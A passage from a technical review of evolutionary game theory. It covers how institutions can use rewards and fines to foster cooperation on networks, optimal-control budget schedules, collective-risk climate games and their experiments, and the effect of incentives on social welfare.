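A defector linked to 20 cooperators earns 36 per round, so it will not copy an ordinary cooperator who receives a payment of 5. If the institution paid nothing, the neighbours would also defect, and the defector would have nobody left to exploit. A payment that keeps some neighbours cooperating also keeps the defector's earnings high, and cooperators in other clusters then copy the defector. Many of these cycles end in full cooperation after about 250 generations, but by then the total cost is prohibitive.

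On the grid and in well-mixed populations, a larger payment per cooperator never reduces cooperation. Here, raising the payment from very small to medium can reduce cooperation while costing more. Very large payments work again because they turn defectors into cooperators, but few institutions could afford them.

Paying only hubs does not solve the problem in the network with few triangles, because its hubs already cooperate and the remaining defectors are found around players with few links, who receive no payments. The advice is less clear for the clustered network. Cimpeanu and colleagues recommend small payments to players with at least about 60% as many links as the largest hub, but they also report that payments restricted to hubs mostly have no effect unless they are extremely large.

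In the network with few triangles, the local rule is harmful across the widest range of settings, but it can also bring full cooperation where the other rules do poorly. Combining it with a minimum number of links almost eliminates the harmful cycles. The combined rule also works in the clustered network, at slightly lower cost than the local rule alone, so Cimpeanu and colleagues recommend it when the institution does not know which type of network it faces.

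The follow-up, *Does Spending More Always Ensure Higher Cooperation*, contradicted their expectation that random copying would make harmful cycles rarer. With the Fermi rule and 2,000 players, payments that are too small can reduce cooperation in clustered networks too. The best schemes still cost at most a tenth as much there as in networks with few triangles.

These results depend partly on the game. Two defectors earn nothing, and a cooperator who meets a defector loses nothing, so cooperation does well on these networks even without payments, which leaves little for them to improve. The same payments might do more good in a harsher dilemma with less cooperation at the start.

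### Dividing a fixed budget among unequal players

Hubs matter in a different way when the institution has a fixed sum to spend on each group. *Optimal distribution of incentives for public cooperation in heterogeneous interaction environments* (Chen and Perc, 2014) simulates a public goods game on networks with hubs and varies how the institution divides that sum between players with many links and players with few.

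If contributions grow little or not at all, dividing rewards equally among cooperators works best for medium budgets. If contributions double, the institution should give larger rewards to cooperators with many links. These cooperators then earn more than comparable defectors, so cooperation takes over the hubs and spreads to everyone linked to them.

The best way to divide fines depends on how people judge success. If they compare total earnings, the institution should fine hubs more heavily, because defecting hubs would otherwise be the richest and most influential examples. If they compare average earnings per link, it should fine hubs less, because most defectors have few links and concentrating the fines on hubs leaves them unpunished and able to spread defection.

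Rewarding hubs helps while cooperators and defectors are still competing for them, but wastes money once cooperators hold them. Chen and Perc's advice to reward hubs is therefore consistent with the failure of hub payments in Cimpeanu and colleagues' study.

Some cooperators also reward or punish others. In *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions*, paying these players substantially increases both cooperation and total payoffs after subtracting the institution's costs, while paying cooperators who do neither has little effect.

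### What the institution has to know

Every reward scheme requires the institution to recognise cooperators. The more selective rules require additional information:

| Rule | Additional information | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop above a total number of cooperators | The level of cooperation in the whole population | Stopping too early traps the population near the threshold |
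| Pay cooperators with defecting neighbours | Who is linked to whom, and how each neighbour behaves | On a grid, the institution has to pay everyone at about ten times the cost |
| Pay players with many links | The number of links each player has | Payments miss the players whom others copy |
| Pay just enough to beat a defecting neighbour | The earnings of everyone in the neighbourhood | On a grid, costs rise slightly |

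The number of links is often easy to find, for example on a social media site, but behaviour in each neighbourhood is harder to observe. In the grid example with random copying, the local rule saves about 1.9 million before monitoring costs, or 188 per player over the whole run. Local monitoring is worthwhile there only if it costs less than that.

On a network with hubs, the institution also needs to know how clustered the network is before it chooses a payment. A medium-sized reward that only wastes money in one network can increase defection in another, so an institution that cannot measure the clustering may do better to pay very little or nothing.

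## Varying the budget over time with optimal control

The schemes so far fix the size of a payment or budget, and at most decide when to switch it on or off. An institution can also adjust its budget continually as cooperation spreads. Finding the cheapest way to do this is a problem in optimal control, the branch of mathematics that engineers use to plan things such as a rocket's thrust throughout its flight.

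### The control problem

Wang, Chen and Szolnoki (2019), in *Exploring optimal institutional incentives for public cooperation*, use the public goods game in a very large population. The institution spends a budget of nu per group on either rewards or fines. With a leverage of 1, the share of cooperators x changes as follows:

rewards: dx/dt = x(1 − x) × [u(1 − (1 − x)^n)/x − g]

fines: dx/dt = x(1 − x) × [u(1 − x^n)/(1 − x) − g]

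The terms containing u are the same average reward and fine as under a fixed budget, except that u can now change at every moment. The institution chooses u(t) to take cooperation from a starting share x₀ to a target such as 99% at the lowest cumulative cost

J = ∫ (nu)²/2 dt

The integral runs until the population reaches the target level of cooperation, however long that takes. The target has to be below 100% because, under the replicator equation, cooperation approaches 100% but never reaches it.

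The cost is quadratic, so doubling the budget quadruples the cost per unit of time. J also includes the whole budget for groups with nobody to reward or fine, whereas Chen and colleagues assume the institution spends nothing on those groups.

Wang and colleagues solve the problem with the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation. Let V(x) be the lowest possible cost of getting from x to the target. If the institution follows the best plan, V falls at each moment by exactly the cost it incurs. With any other budget, it incurs more cost than V falls. In symbols,

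minimum over u of [(nu)²/2 + V′(x) × dx/dt] = 0

where V′ is the slope of V. With a deadline, V would also depend on the time left, and the equation would have another term. The minimum gives u in terms of the slope, and putting this back into the equation leaves two possible slopes. One is zero, which means spending nothing, and the other gives the best budget.

### Twice the break-even budget

A shorter route leads to the same answer. Let u_min be the break-even budget at the current level of cooperation, which just offsets the defector's advantage. Cooperation grows at a speed proportional to u − u_min, and the institution incurs costs at a rate proportional to u². The cost of each small step forward is therefore proportional to

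u² / (u − u_min)

What the institution spends on one step doesn't change the cost of the next, so it can minimise each step separately. Setting the derivative to zero gives 2u(u − u_min) = u², or

u = 2u_min

A smaller budget takes too long, and a larger one costs too much per unit of time. The explicit formulas are

reward budget = 2gx / (1 − (1 − x)^n)

fine budget = 2g(1 − x) / (1 − x^n)

In the example of Wang and colleagues, groups have five members, r = 3 and c = 1, so g is 0.4. The best budgets per member are:

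| Share of cooperators | Reward budget | Fine budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 75% | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| 90% | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| 99% | 0.79 | 0.16 |

The two budgets move in opposite directions, but each buys an average incentive of 0.8 per recipient, or 2g, at every level of cooperation. Under either one, the replicator equation becomes

dx/dt = gx(1 − x)

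Rewards and fines therefore produce the same trajectory, and cooperation takes about 11.5 units of time to rise from 50% to 99%. An institution that pays a set price per head could produce this trajectory with a constant incentive of 0.8.

The optimal plan has a cumulative cost of 68.57 for rewards and 7.79 for fines, compared with about 89 and 10.7 under a constant budget of 0.5 per member. In both cases it costs less than the alternatives Wang and colleagues tried, although cooperation initially grows faster under at least one of them.

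### Why fines cost so much less in the example

Rewards and fines cost the same at 50% cooperation, but at 99% the reward budget is almost five times the fine budget. Because the cost per unit of time grows with the square of the budget, rewards then cost about 24 times as much per unit of time. The population also spends more than half of the transition between 90% and 99% cooperation, where the difference is largest.

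J squares the budget, so it is not an amount of money and it exaggerates the difference between rewards and fines. The budgets themselves add up to 39 units per group for rewards and 13 for fines, a ratio of three rather than nine. If the institution spends nothing on groups without a defector, the total for fines falls to about 7.

The cost also depends on the starting level of cooperation. Fines are expensive below 50%, so a population that starts at 50% avoids that expense. From 1% to 99%, rewards and fines have the same cumulative cost, about 76. Switching from rewards to fines at 50% would cut it to about 16. Wang and colleagues conclude that fines are cheaper from almost any starting point, but that is because their target is 99%, which makes the break-even starting point 1%.

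### Quadratic and linear costs

The factor of two comes from the quadratic cost. If the institution only wants to minimize total spending, the cost of each step is proportional to u/(u − u_min), which falls as u rises. The best plan is then to spend at the maximum rate until cooperation reaches the target.

The table compares budgets that stay at a constant multiple of the break-even level, for rewards between 50% and 99% cooperation:

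| Multiple of break-even | Time taken | Cumulative cost J | Money per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 115 | 207 | 216 |
| 1.5 | 23 | 77 | 59 |
| 2 | 11.5 | 69 | 39 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 77 | 29 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 107 | 24 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 190 | 22 |

Any reward schedule in this model must spend at least 19.6 units per group to reach the target, and the schedule that minimises J spends exactly twice that.

More generally, if the cost rises with the budget to the power m, the best budget is m/(m − 1) times the break-even level. This multiple is 3 for m = 1.5 and 1.5 for m = 3. A quadratic cost suits an institution that has to borrow or raise emergency taxes, because each extra unit is harder to raise than the last. An institution that already has the money is closer to the linear case.

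J also includes no penalty for delay. Spending three times the break-even budget instead of twice would halve the time to reach 99% cooperation and raise J by only an eighth, which many institutions would probably accept. Monitoring costs also favor a larger budget, because the institution pays them for as long as the campaign lasts. Near full cooperation, the best reward budget is 0.8 and adds 8 to J per unit of time. If monitoring adds another 2, the best budget rises to about 0.97.

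The advice to spend as fast as possible also has a limit that the replicator equation hides. In that equation, doubling the cooperators' lead doubles the speed at which others copy them. Under the Fermi rule, the probability of copying can't exceed 1, so a very large incentive adds cost without adding speed. In a large population, the Fermi rule gives

dx/dt = x(1 − x) × tanh(β(θ − g)/2)

where θ is the average incentive per recipient and the function tanh levels off at 1. With g = 0.4, the cheapest incentives are:

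| Selection intensity β | Linear cost | Quadratic cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.57 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.70 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The rule of twice the gap is therefore a good approximation for a quadratic cost unless selection is strong. For a linear cost, the best incentive is finite, but it depends heavily on how strongly people respond to payoffs, which the institution may not know.

The factor of two also holds when players misread one another's payoffs, although the break-even incentive can then vary with the share of cooperators. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency of cooperation incentives in evolutionary population games under payoff-observation errors*, prove this for weak selection and find numerically that the best plan costs less as selection becomes stronger.

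### After the population reaches the target

The calculation of J stops at 99% cooperation, but defectors still have their advantage at that point. If the institution stops paying, cooperation declines at the rate gx(1 − x), exactly as fast as it grew under the best plan, and returns to 50% after another 11.5 units of time.

Zino, Ye and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *Equilibrium Selection in Replicator Equations Using Adaptive-Gain Control*, for incentives that adjust to the population's behaviour. In a prisoner's dilemma, such as the donation game, no scheme of this type can guarantee full cooperation if its incentive fades to zero. But in games where cooperating is the better choice once enough others do it, the institution only has to get the population past the tipping point and can then withdraw the incentive.

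In the example, holding cooperation at 99% with rewards takes the break-even budget of 1.98 per group per unit of time. After about 20 units of time, the institution has spent as much on staying at 99% as on getting there from 50%. With fines, it has to keep 0.41 per group available but spends only about 0.02. For an institution that plans to operate for years, this difference between rewards and fines matters more than how it schedules spending while raising cooperation.

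If players also switch strategy at random, a larger budget lets the institution sustain more cooperation, according to *Replicator-mutator dynamics for public goods games with institutional incentives*.

### Networks and the choice of tool

*Optimization of institutional incentives for cooperation in structured populations* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) extends the problem to a donation game on networks where everyone has k neighbours. The institution rewards a cooperator or fines a defector for each interaction, so the cost, which is again quadratic, depends on how many people receive an incentive.

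The best incentive is still twice the break-even level, which depends on how strategies spread. With b = 2, c = 1 and four neighbours, the results for weak selection are:

| How strategies spread | Break-even incentive | Best incentive |
|---|---|---|
| A random player dies and the neighbours compete for the place | c − b/k = 0.5 | 1 |
| A player keeps its strategy or copies any neighbour, with successful players more likely to be copied | c − b/(k + 2) = 0.67 | 1.33 |
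| A player compares itself with one random neighbour | c = 1 | 2 |
| A successful player reproduces and its offspring replaces a random neighbour | c = 1 | 2 |

In the two cases where less than c is enough, clustering favours cooperation because cooperators tend to have neighbours who help them. Under the death rule in the first row, cooperation would spread without any incentive if b/k exceeded c.

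The best incentive is the same for rewards and fines and stays constant as cooperation spreads. Wang and colleagues point out that the institution therefore doesn't need to track the level of cooperation, which saves monitoring costs. It still has to recognise individual cooperators or defectors and to know when the population has reached the target.

Which tool is cheaper depends on the start and the target. Let δ be the distance between the target and full cooperation, so that a target of 99% means δ = 0.01. Apart from a common factor, the costs of rewards and fines are

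R = ln((1 − x₀)/δ) − (1 − x₀ − δ)

F = ln((1 − δ)/x₀) − (1 − x₀ − δ)

Fines are cheaper if x₀ is greater than δ, and rewards are cheaper if it is smaller. For example, an institution that wants to raise cooperation from 5% to 80% faces mostly defectors along the way, and fines cost two and a half times as much as rewards. If it wants to raise cooperation from 50% to 99%, rewards cost about 18 times as much as fines. Unlike the factor of two, the condition on x₀ and δ does not depend on the quadratic cost. It is the same if the institution minimises the money it spends.

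In computer simulations on random networks, small-world networks and networks with hubs, the predicted incentive also had the lowest cost. However, the theory assumes weak selection, so it does not rule out the harmful cycles that Cimpeanu and colleagues found on networks with hubs, among players who responded much more strongly to payoffs.

### A fixed mix of rewards and fines

*Optimally combined incentive for cooperation among interacting agents in population games* (Wang, Cao and Chen, 2023) considers an institution that uses both rewards and punishments throughout. Each cooperator receives pu and each defector loses (1 − p)u, where the institution sets the share p once. Together these raise a cooperator's payoff relative to a defector's by u for any p, so the best incentive is again 2c, and p affects only the cost.

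If d = 1 − x₀ − δ is the distance to the target, the cheapest share of rewards is

p = (F − d) / (R + F − 2d)

If F is no larger than d, fines alone are cheapest, and if R is no larger than d, rewards alone are. The expanded version of this formula in the paper has a misprint in the numerator, which would give the wrong share even when R and F are equal. The correct formula gives these costs, in the same units as R and F:

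| Start | Target | Rewards alone | Fines alone | Best fixed mix | Share of rewards in the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 0.81 | 2.02 | 0.81 | 96% |
| 10% | 90% | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.10 | 50% |
| 10% | 99% | 3.61 | 1.40 | 1.32 | 16% |
| 50% | 99% | 3.42 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0% |

Mixing rewards and punishments helps because it keeps spending steady. With equal shares of each, the institution spends the same amount at every level of cooperation, which avoids the peaks that a quadratic cost penalises. With a linear cost this advantage disappears, because the cost of a mix is the weighted average of the costs of reward and punishment, so it can never be lower than the cheaper of the two.

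Even with a quadratic cost, switching from rewards to fines partway costs much less than using a fixed mix of the two. Raising the share of cooperators from 10% to 90% costs 1.10 with the best fixed mix, but 0.38 if the institution rewards cooperators until they reach 50% and fines defectors after that.

### Budget caps

None of these solutions limits how much the institution can spend at once. A cap is easy to add to the quadratic problem. The cost of each step falls as the budget rises towards twice the break-even level, so the institution should follow the rule until spending reaches the cap and then keep spending at the cap. In the example with g = 0.4, a cap of 0.6 per member on rewards takes effect at about 75% cooperation. As under a fixed budget, rewards can't bring full cooperation if the cap is below g.

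Paarporn, Eksin and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal control policies for evolutionary dynamics with environmental feedback*, study capped incentives in a game with a shared resource that cooperators restore and defectors degrade. When the resource is low, the institution can raise or lower the payoff for mutual cooperation by up to one unit. Its goal is to maximize the resource over 100 units of time, and its incentives cost nothing. They prove that the best incentive is always at one of its two limits, a policy control theorists call bang-bang.

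In their simulations, this policy makes a resource that would otherwise settle at an intermediate level swing between abundance and depletion, because the institution discourages cooperation near each peak and encourages it again soon afterwards. This may be partly because the objective adds up the square of the resource level, which favours large swings over a steady level with the same average. A fishery manager would probably prefer the steady level. Where the resource collapses without intervention, none of the policies they computed prevented its depletion.

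A cap can also apply to total spending. *Equilibration Analysis and Control of Coordinating Decision-Making Populations* (2022) looks for the targeted rewards that make the most people switch without exceeding a given sum. One of its methods picks people one by one, according to how much progress each reward produces per unit of money, and stops when the institution can't afford to switch anyone else.

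When the budget is limited, it also matters whether a payment's effect lasts. *Optimal policy design for innovation diffusion* (2025) models people's inclination to adopt a new technology and distinguishes short-term from long-term incentives. The effect of short-term incentives disappears as soon as the money runs out, while the effect of long-term incentives persists. All incentives in the imitation models above are short-term, because players respond only to current payoffs.

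### Adjusting the incentive without knowing the game

An institution has to know g to spend twice the break-even budget. Feedback control avoids this by adjusting the incentive to what people do. In the scheme of Zino and colleagues, the incentive grows as long as there are defectors, and faster when there are more of them. In one example, it grows at a rate of 40% per unit of time when almost everyone defects and 4% when a tenth of the population does. The institution has to know the share of defectors, but it needs only a rough upper limit on the payoffs.

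In a prisoner's dilemma, the scheme works only if the institution rewards cooperators for meeting other cooperators. Rewarding them for meeting defectors helps at the start but can't sustain full cooperation, because hardly any defectors are left to meet once nearly everyone cooperates.

This reduces the information the institution needs, but it doesn't save money. The incentive never falls, so it can end up much larger than necessary, and once everyone cooperates, the institution pays it to everyone. Raising the incentive more slowly usually leads to a smaller final incentive, and Zino and colleagues suggest letting it decay when it is too high. Fines would avoid most of the continuing cost, but their scheme only adds to payoffs.

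They also measure the total incentive over time, without squaring it, in a game with a tipping point. Faster adjustment lowers this total, as the linear calculation predicts, but it can raise the peak incentive.

*Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) models players who plan ahead instead of imitating one another. The planner has to learn their preferences over many seasons. The aim is an incentive scheme whose average loss compared with the best possible scheme shrinks to zero. Its payments and charges should also balance out on average, so that it needs almost no outside money in the long run.

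## Shared goals with a threshold: collective risk and climate agreements

Many shared goals are met only if contributions reach a threshold. A flood wall protects a town only if it is high enough, and many treaties take effect only after a minimum number of countries ratify them. Most of the models so far instead assume that a defector's advantage is the same however many people cooperate. Near a threshold, however, a single contribution can decide the outcome, so an institution may have to reward people only until enough of them contribute.

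### The collective-risk game

In the collective-risk game, each of n players holds an endowment, set to 1 here. Cooperators give up a fraction c of it and defectors give nothing. If at least m players cooperate, everyone keeps what they have left. If fewer do, everyone loses it with probability p.

Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape*, study this game in an evolving population. With six players, a threshold of three, a risk of 90% and c = 0.1, a player can expect these payoffs:

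| Other contributors in the group | Contribute | Withhold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 3, 4 or 5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

A player gains from contributing only if exactly m − 1 others contribute, because the contribution decides whether the group reaches the threshold only then. The player gains 0.8 in that case and loses 0.1 in every other.

In a large population with a share x of cooperators, the chance of being in that position is

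Γ = (n − 1 choose m − 1) × x^(m−1) × (1 − x)^(n−m)

and cooperators lead defectors by pΓ − c. In the example, this is 9x²(1 − x)³ − 0.1. Cooperators trail by 0.08 when they make up 5% of the population, lead by 0.21 at 40%, and trail by 0.09 at 90%. The lead is zero at about 13% and 72%.

The lower of these, 13%, is a tipping point. Below it, most groups fail whatever one player does, and cooperation dies out. Above it, cooperation spreads until it reaches 72%, where so many groups succeed anyway that a further contribution is no longer worth its cost. If the risk is below 29%, players never gain on average by contributing, and cooperation dies out from any starting point.

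The tipping point depends on the model's assumption that contributors still pay c when they lose everything, which leaves them below zero. If they lost only what they had left after contributing, as in experiments, the tipping point would fall to about 4%, while the upper point would barely move.

### Temporary and permanent spending

An institution that aims only to get the population past the tipping point can stop paying after that. In the example, a reward of 0.2 per cooperator raises cooperation from 1% to 13% at a total cost of about 0.19 per member of the population. Fines of the same size would cost about 4.3 per member, because nearly everyone defects at this stage. Cooperation then rises to 72% without further payments, and 95% of groups reach the goal.

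Full cooperation requires permanent spending, because a defector among cooperators still earns 0.1 more than they do. To maintain it with rewards, the institution has to pay everyone at least 0.1 per unit of time, so within two units of time it spends more than the initial campaign cost in total. Fines are again much cheaper to maintain. With either rewards or fines, full cooperation raises the share of successful groups only from 95% to 100%.

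The threshold affects both kinds of spending:

| Contributors a group of six needs | Tipping point | Cooperation settles at | Groups that then succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 55% | 93% |
| 3 | 13% | 72% | 95% |
| 4 | 28% | 87% | 97% |
| 5 | 45% | 98% | 99% |
| 6 | 64% | 100% | 100% |

Cooperation toward a demanding goal is harder to start but easier to maintain. If all six players have to contribute, nobody can rely on the others to meet the goal without them, and even full cooperation continues after temporary incentives end.

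### Chance and group size

A small population can reach the tipping point by chance, without the initial spending. A tipping point of 13% is only six or seven people out of 50, and random switches of strategy sometimes produce that many cooperators. Santos and Pacheco find that at high risk, a population of 50 with a mutation rate of 1% spends most of its time in largely cooperative states wherever it starts. Rewards from an institution would then mainly make cooperation start sooner.

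Larger groups make cooperation harder, because one contribution is less likely to be decisive. If half of each group has to contribute and c = 0.1, the formula for Γ gives the lowest risk at which cooperation can survive in a large population without incentives:

| Group size | Lowest risk |
|---|---|
| 4 | 23% |
| 6 | 29% |
| 12 | 42% |
| 24 | 61% |
| 48 | 86% |

Santos and Pacheco therefore suggest that several regional agreements may work better than one world summit. They also find that mixed group sizes help on networks with hubs, especially when the risk is high. With a fixed threshold, large groups reach the goal easily, so the well-connected players at their centres do well. If those players cooperate, members of smaller groups copy them.

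### Experiments with real money

Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the game in a 2008 experiment. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that repeated part of the experiment, describes the design. Each player in a group of six received €40, and the group had ten rounds to collect €120. In each round, a player could give €0, €2 or €4. If the group reached the target, its contributions paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change and the players kept the money they had not given. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%.

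A player who gives an equal share keeps €20. If nobody gives anything, each player can expect €4 at the highest risk, €20 at the middle risk of 50% and €36 at the lowest, so a group has a clear financial reason to give only at the highest risk. Even at that risk, only about half of the groups reached the target, compared with one in ten at 50%.

In *Assessing the impact of costly punishment and group size*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2016) added fines to a similar game with 720 students at Wenzhou University in China. Each student started with 20 units and could give 0, 1 or 2 in each of ten rounds. The target was 10 units per member, and the risk of loss in most sessions was 50%. Anyone who gave nothing in a round was fined 3 units with a fixed probability. Each fine cost 1 unit to impose, split equally among the whole group.

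The table gives the average total contribution per member:

| Group size | No fines | Certain fines |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.58 | 10.00 |
| 5 | 4.79 | 10.15 |
| 10 | 4.03 | 10.25 |

Without fines, about one in ten groups of five reached the target, the same rate as in Milinski's experiment. Larger groups failed more often. When fines were certain, every group of ten succeeded, but only 16 groups of that size took part across all conditions.

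Fines changed behaviour substantially only when their probability was above 80%. In a group of five that will succeed anyway, a player who gives nothing in a round saves 1 unit and expects to lose 3.2 units times the probability of a fine, so a probability above about 31% should be enough to deter free riding. Players who gave nothing also underestimated their chance of being caught. An institution that relies on the calculated minimum could therefore spend money on inspections and still miss the target.

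### One institution or many

Vítor Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco used a 2013 model to examine whether a population should have one sanctioning institution or one in each group. They describe the model in *Climate change governance, cooperation and self-organization* (Pacheco, Vasconcelos and Santos, 2014).

The population has 100 members, who play in groups of four. Three members of a group have to contribute 0.1 each. Some contributors, called punishers, also pay a tax of 0.03. A local institution needs one punisher in the group and fines each defector there 0.3. A global institution needs 25 punishers in the population and then fines every defector.

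Local institutions considerably increase the share of groups that reach the goal, especially when the risk is low. A global institution increases it only slightly. Neither type withstands second-order free riding, but frequent changes of strategy help because they keep creating new punishers.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Combination of institutional incentives for cooperative governance of risky commons*, let those who pay the tax reward contributors as well as fine defectors. They keep the same tax and group size, and the total incentive is again 0.3. At a risk of 20%, which is too low to sustain cooperation without incentives, these shares of groups reach the goal:

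| Institution | Fines only | Rewards only |
|---|---|---|
| One in each group | 56.60% | 99.87% |
| One for the whole population | 0.07% | 0.07% |

The global institution fails because second-order free riders displace the taxpayers. Once fewer than 25 taxpayers remain, incentives stop everywhere. Local institutions can survive in some groups while they collapse in others.

Local rewards do so well because they benefit even the first taxpayer in a group of defectors, who spends 0.13 and receives 0.3. With fines, the first taxpayer spends the same 0.13 and receives nothing, while only three other people lose money.

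However, the model does not specify where the reward money comes from. One member's tax of 0.03 can trigger a reward of 0.3 for each of the four members, a total of 1.2, which is forty times the tax. Even if all four pay, the rewards are ten times the taxes collected. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their incentive budget is unconstrained. In another version, the fund equals the taxes multiplied by a fixed factor. Rewards still work better than fines in that version, but they improve the success rate less than they do with an unconstrained budget.

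*A new electoral bottom-up model of institutional governance* lets group members vote on whether their local institution should use rewards or punishments, provided enough of them agree to have an institution. This produces more cooperation than earlier designs, particularly when risk is low.

### A fixed budget from outside

In *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas*, Góis, Santos and colleagues (2019) assume an institution with its own money. As in Chen and colleagues' model, the institution divides a fixed sum among each group's cooperators or defectors.

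A small budget has a large effect in this game. With 0.02 per member in the earlier six-player example, the results for a large population are:

| Use of the budget | Tipping point | Cooperation settles at |
|---|---|---|
| No incentives | 13% | 72% |
| Rewards | None | 76% |
| Fines | 11% | 100% |
| Rewards up to 50% cooperation, then fines | None | 100% |

Rewards remove the tipping point because a lone contributor collects the group's whole budget of 0.12, which exceeds the contribution of 0.1. Fines hardly help when few players contribute, but they make full cooperation stable because a lone defector loses 0.12. Switching from rewards to fines achieves both effects. If contributing always left a player 0.1 worse off, the same policy would need a budget of about 0.05. Here the risk of collective loss provides much of the incentive to contribute at intermediate levels of cooperation.

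Góis and colleagues simulate a population of 50 in groups of ten, with a budget of 0.025 per member. More groups reach the goal with rewards than with fines when the risk is low, and slightly more reach it with fines when the risk is high. Switching between the two at 50% works best at every level of risk. If the goal requires three of the ten members to contribute, switching is only marginally better than rewards alone, but if it requires seven and the risk is low, the institution needs both rewards and fines.

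At low risk, switching too late does much less harm than switching too early, so an institution that cannot measure cooperation precisely should continue rewards for longer. This advice conflicts with Sun and colleagues' conclusion that rewards alone are best, but their rewards do not shrink as the number of contributors grows, whereas rewards from a fixed budget do.

### The expected cost in a finite population

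In 2025, Duong and colleagues extended their cost calculations to games in which the defector's advantage depends on the number of cooperators. The formula for the smallest sufficient incentive still holds if the average advantage over all mixed states takes the place of the constant g. In the collective-risk game, it becomes

θ₀ = c − p(N − n)/(n(N − 1)) + ln(ω/(1 − ω))/((N − 1)β)

The formula does not depend on the threshold m, because m affects where a contribution is decisive but not how often on average. In the six-player example with a population of 100, β = 1 and a target of 99%, θ₀ is only 0.004. At β = 10, the formula implies no incentive is necessary.

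These figures are misleading because the formula assumes that the population becomes uniform before the next mutant appears. In this game, the population can stay near 72% cooperation for a very long time. At β = 10, it has less than one chance in a million of climbing from there to full cooperation before it falls back. The institution would keep paying, and new mutants would appear long before the population became uniform.

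An incentive above c removes this trap, since cooperators then lead at every mixture. For such incentives, Duong and colleagues derive limits for very weak and very strong selection. They weight episodes by the long-run shares of cooperation and defection instead of assuming equal chances. With 100 players, θ = 0.2 and a leverage of 1, the costs per episode are:

| Selection | Rewards | Fines | Cheaper of the two at each step |
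|---|---|---|---|
| Very weak | N²θH = 10,355 | N²θH = 10,355 | 2,753 |
| Very strong | N²θ = 2,000 | N²θ/(N − 1) = 20.2 | 20.2 |

H is again the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1). Under weak selection, the game makes no difference, because people ignore payoffs. Under strong selection, almost every episode starts with one defector among cooperators, and the defector soon switches. During that time, the institution rewards the other 99 players or fines only the defector.

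Between these limits, Duong and colleagues calculate the cost numerically for 20 players in groups of five with a threshold of two. They find the same phase transition as in the donation game. A higher risk makes the dip in cost more pronounced, probably because the mixed state is then harder to leave and a larger incentive is more useful for ending it.

The analysis also covers two-player games in a population of ten. One of these, the stag hunt, has a tipping point but no stable mixture. When selection is strong, the cost rises to a peak as the incentive grows, drops sharply and then appears to level off. However, the plots use a logarithmic scale, which can make a steady rise look flat. Once cooperators have the advantage at every mixture, the cost must rise in proportion to the incentive here too.

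The hawk–dove game has a stable mixture but no tipping point, because players do better being aggressive when others are peaceful and peaceful when others are aggressive. The cost of rewarding peaceful players rises steadily with the incentive, whereas the cost of fines and of the mixed scheme dips when selection is strong. A larger incentive can therefore save money only in some games and with some tools, so an institution has to know which kind of dilemma it faces.

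### Real climate agreements

Climate agreements have no outside payer, so the budget has to come from the countries whose behaviour it is meant to change. In the six-player example, charging every country 0.02 would fund the policy of switching from rewards to fines, but a body that could collect the charge from defectors could also fine them. Góis and colleagues note that sanctions are practically impossible to enforce globally. They see more promise in rewards, including benefits from other agreements that countries do not want to leave, and point to the Paris Agreement's funding for developing countries as a possible start.

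The case for local institutions also depends on whether groups succeed or fail separately. In these models they do, because each group has its own threshold and suffers its own disaster. A region can build its own flood defences, but it cannot stabilise the climate if other regions keep emitting. *Economic experiments support Ostrom's polycentric approach to mitigating climate change* studies a shared goal by giving nine players a joint target of €180 and, in some treatments, dividing them into three subgroups. The results support the approach of the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who favoured many overlapping centres of decision-making over a single authority.

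Another difficulty is that nobody knows exactly where the dangerous threshold lies. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) found that groups almost always avoided a known threshold, even when they were unsure how much damage crossing it would do. But cooperation collapsed when they were unsure where the threshold was.

The formula for Γ helps explain this. If several thresholds are equally likely, the chance that one contribution is decisive is at most one divided by their number. With a risk of 90% and a contribution of 0.1, nine possible thresholds are enough that contributing never raises a player's expected payoff. Pacheco and colleagues find a similar sudden shift in their model and suggest short-term goals, which are easier to define. An institution might therefore get more cooperation by spending money on locating the threshold than by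 spending the same amount on rewards.

The risk may also change. *Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality* points out that most models hold it fixed, although perceptions of risk change as countries adopt and carry out policies. If successful cooperation makes disaster seem unlikely, countries have less reason to keep cooperating. In the six-player example, cooperation would break down once the perceived risk fell below 29%, and an institution that had stopped paying after the tipping point would have to resume payments.

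## When more cooperation is not worth its cost

An institution can reach its cooperation target at the lowest possible cost and still leave people worse off than another scheme would. That cost leaves out what people lose in fines or gain in rewards, and the target only counts cooperators. Social welfare, the total payoff of all players minus the institution's spending, accounts for all of this. Han, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cooperation versus social welfare* that welfare should be the main objective, because more cooperation often does not increase welfare when there are hidden costs.

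### Transfers and destroyed value

In the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, each cooperator adds 1 to the total payoff. Suppose an institution uses an incentive of 1.1 per person with a leverage of 1. A reward moves 1.1 from the institution to a cooperator, so welfare stays the same. A fine costs the institution 1.1 and takes another 1.1 from the defector, so welfare falls by 2.2. For 100 players, one round gives:

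| Cooperators | Payoff from the game | Welfare with rewards | Welfare with fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | −188 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | −60 |
| 90 | 90 | 90 | 68 |
| 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 |

This assumes that nobody receives what the defector loses, as with a prison sentence. If the punishment is a fine that the institution collects, it is a transfer too, and only the cost of enforcement reduces welfare.

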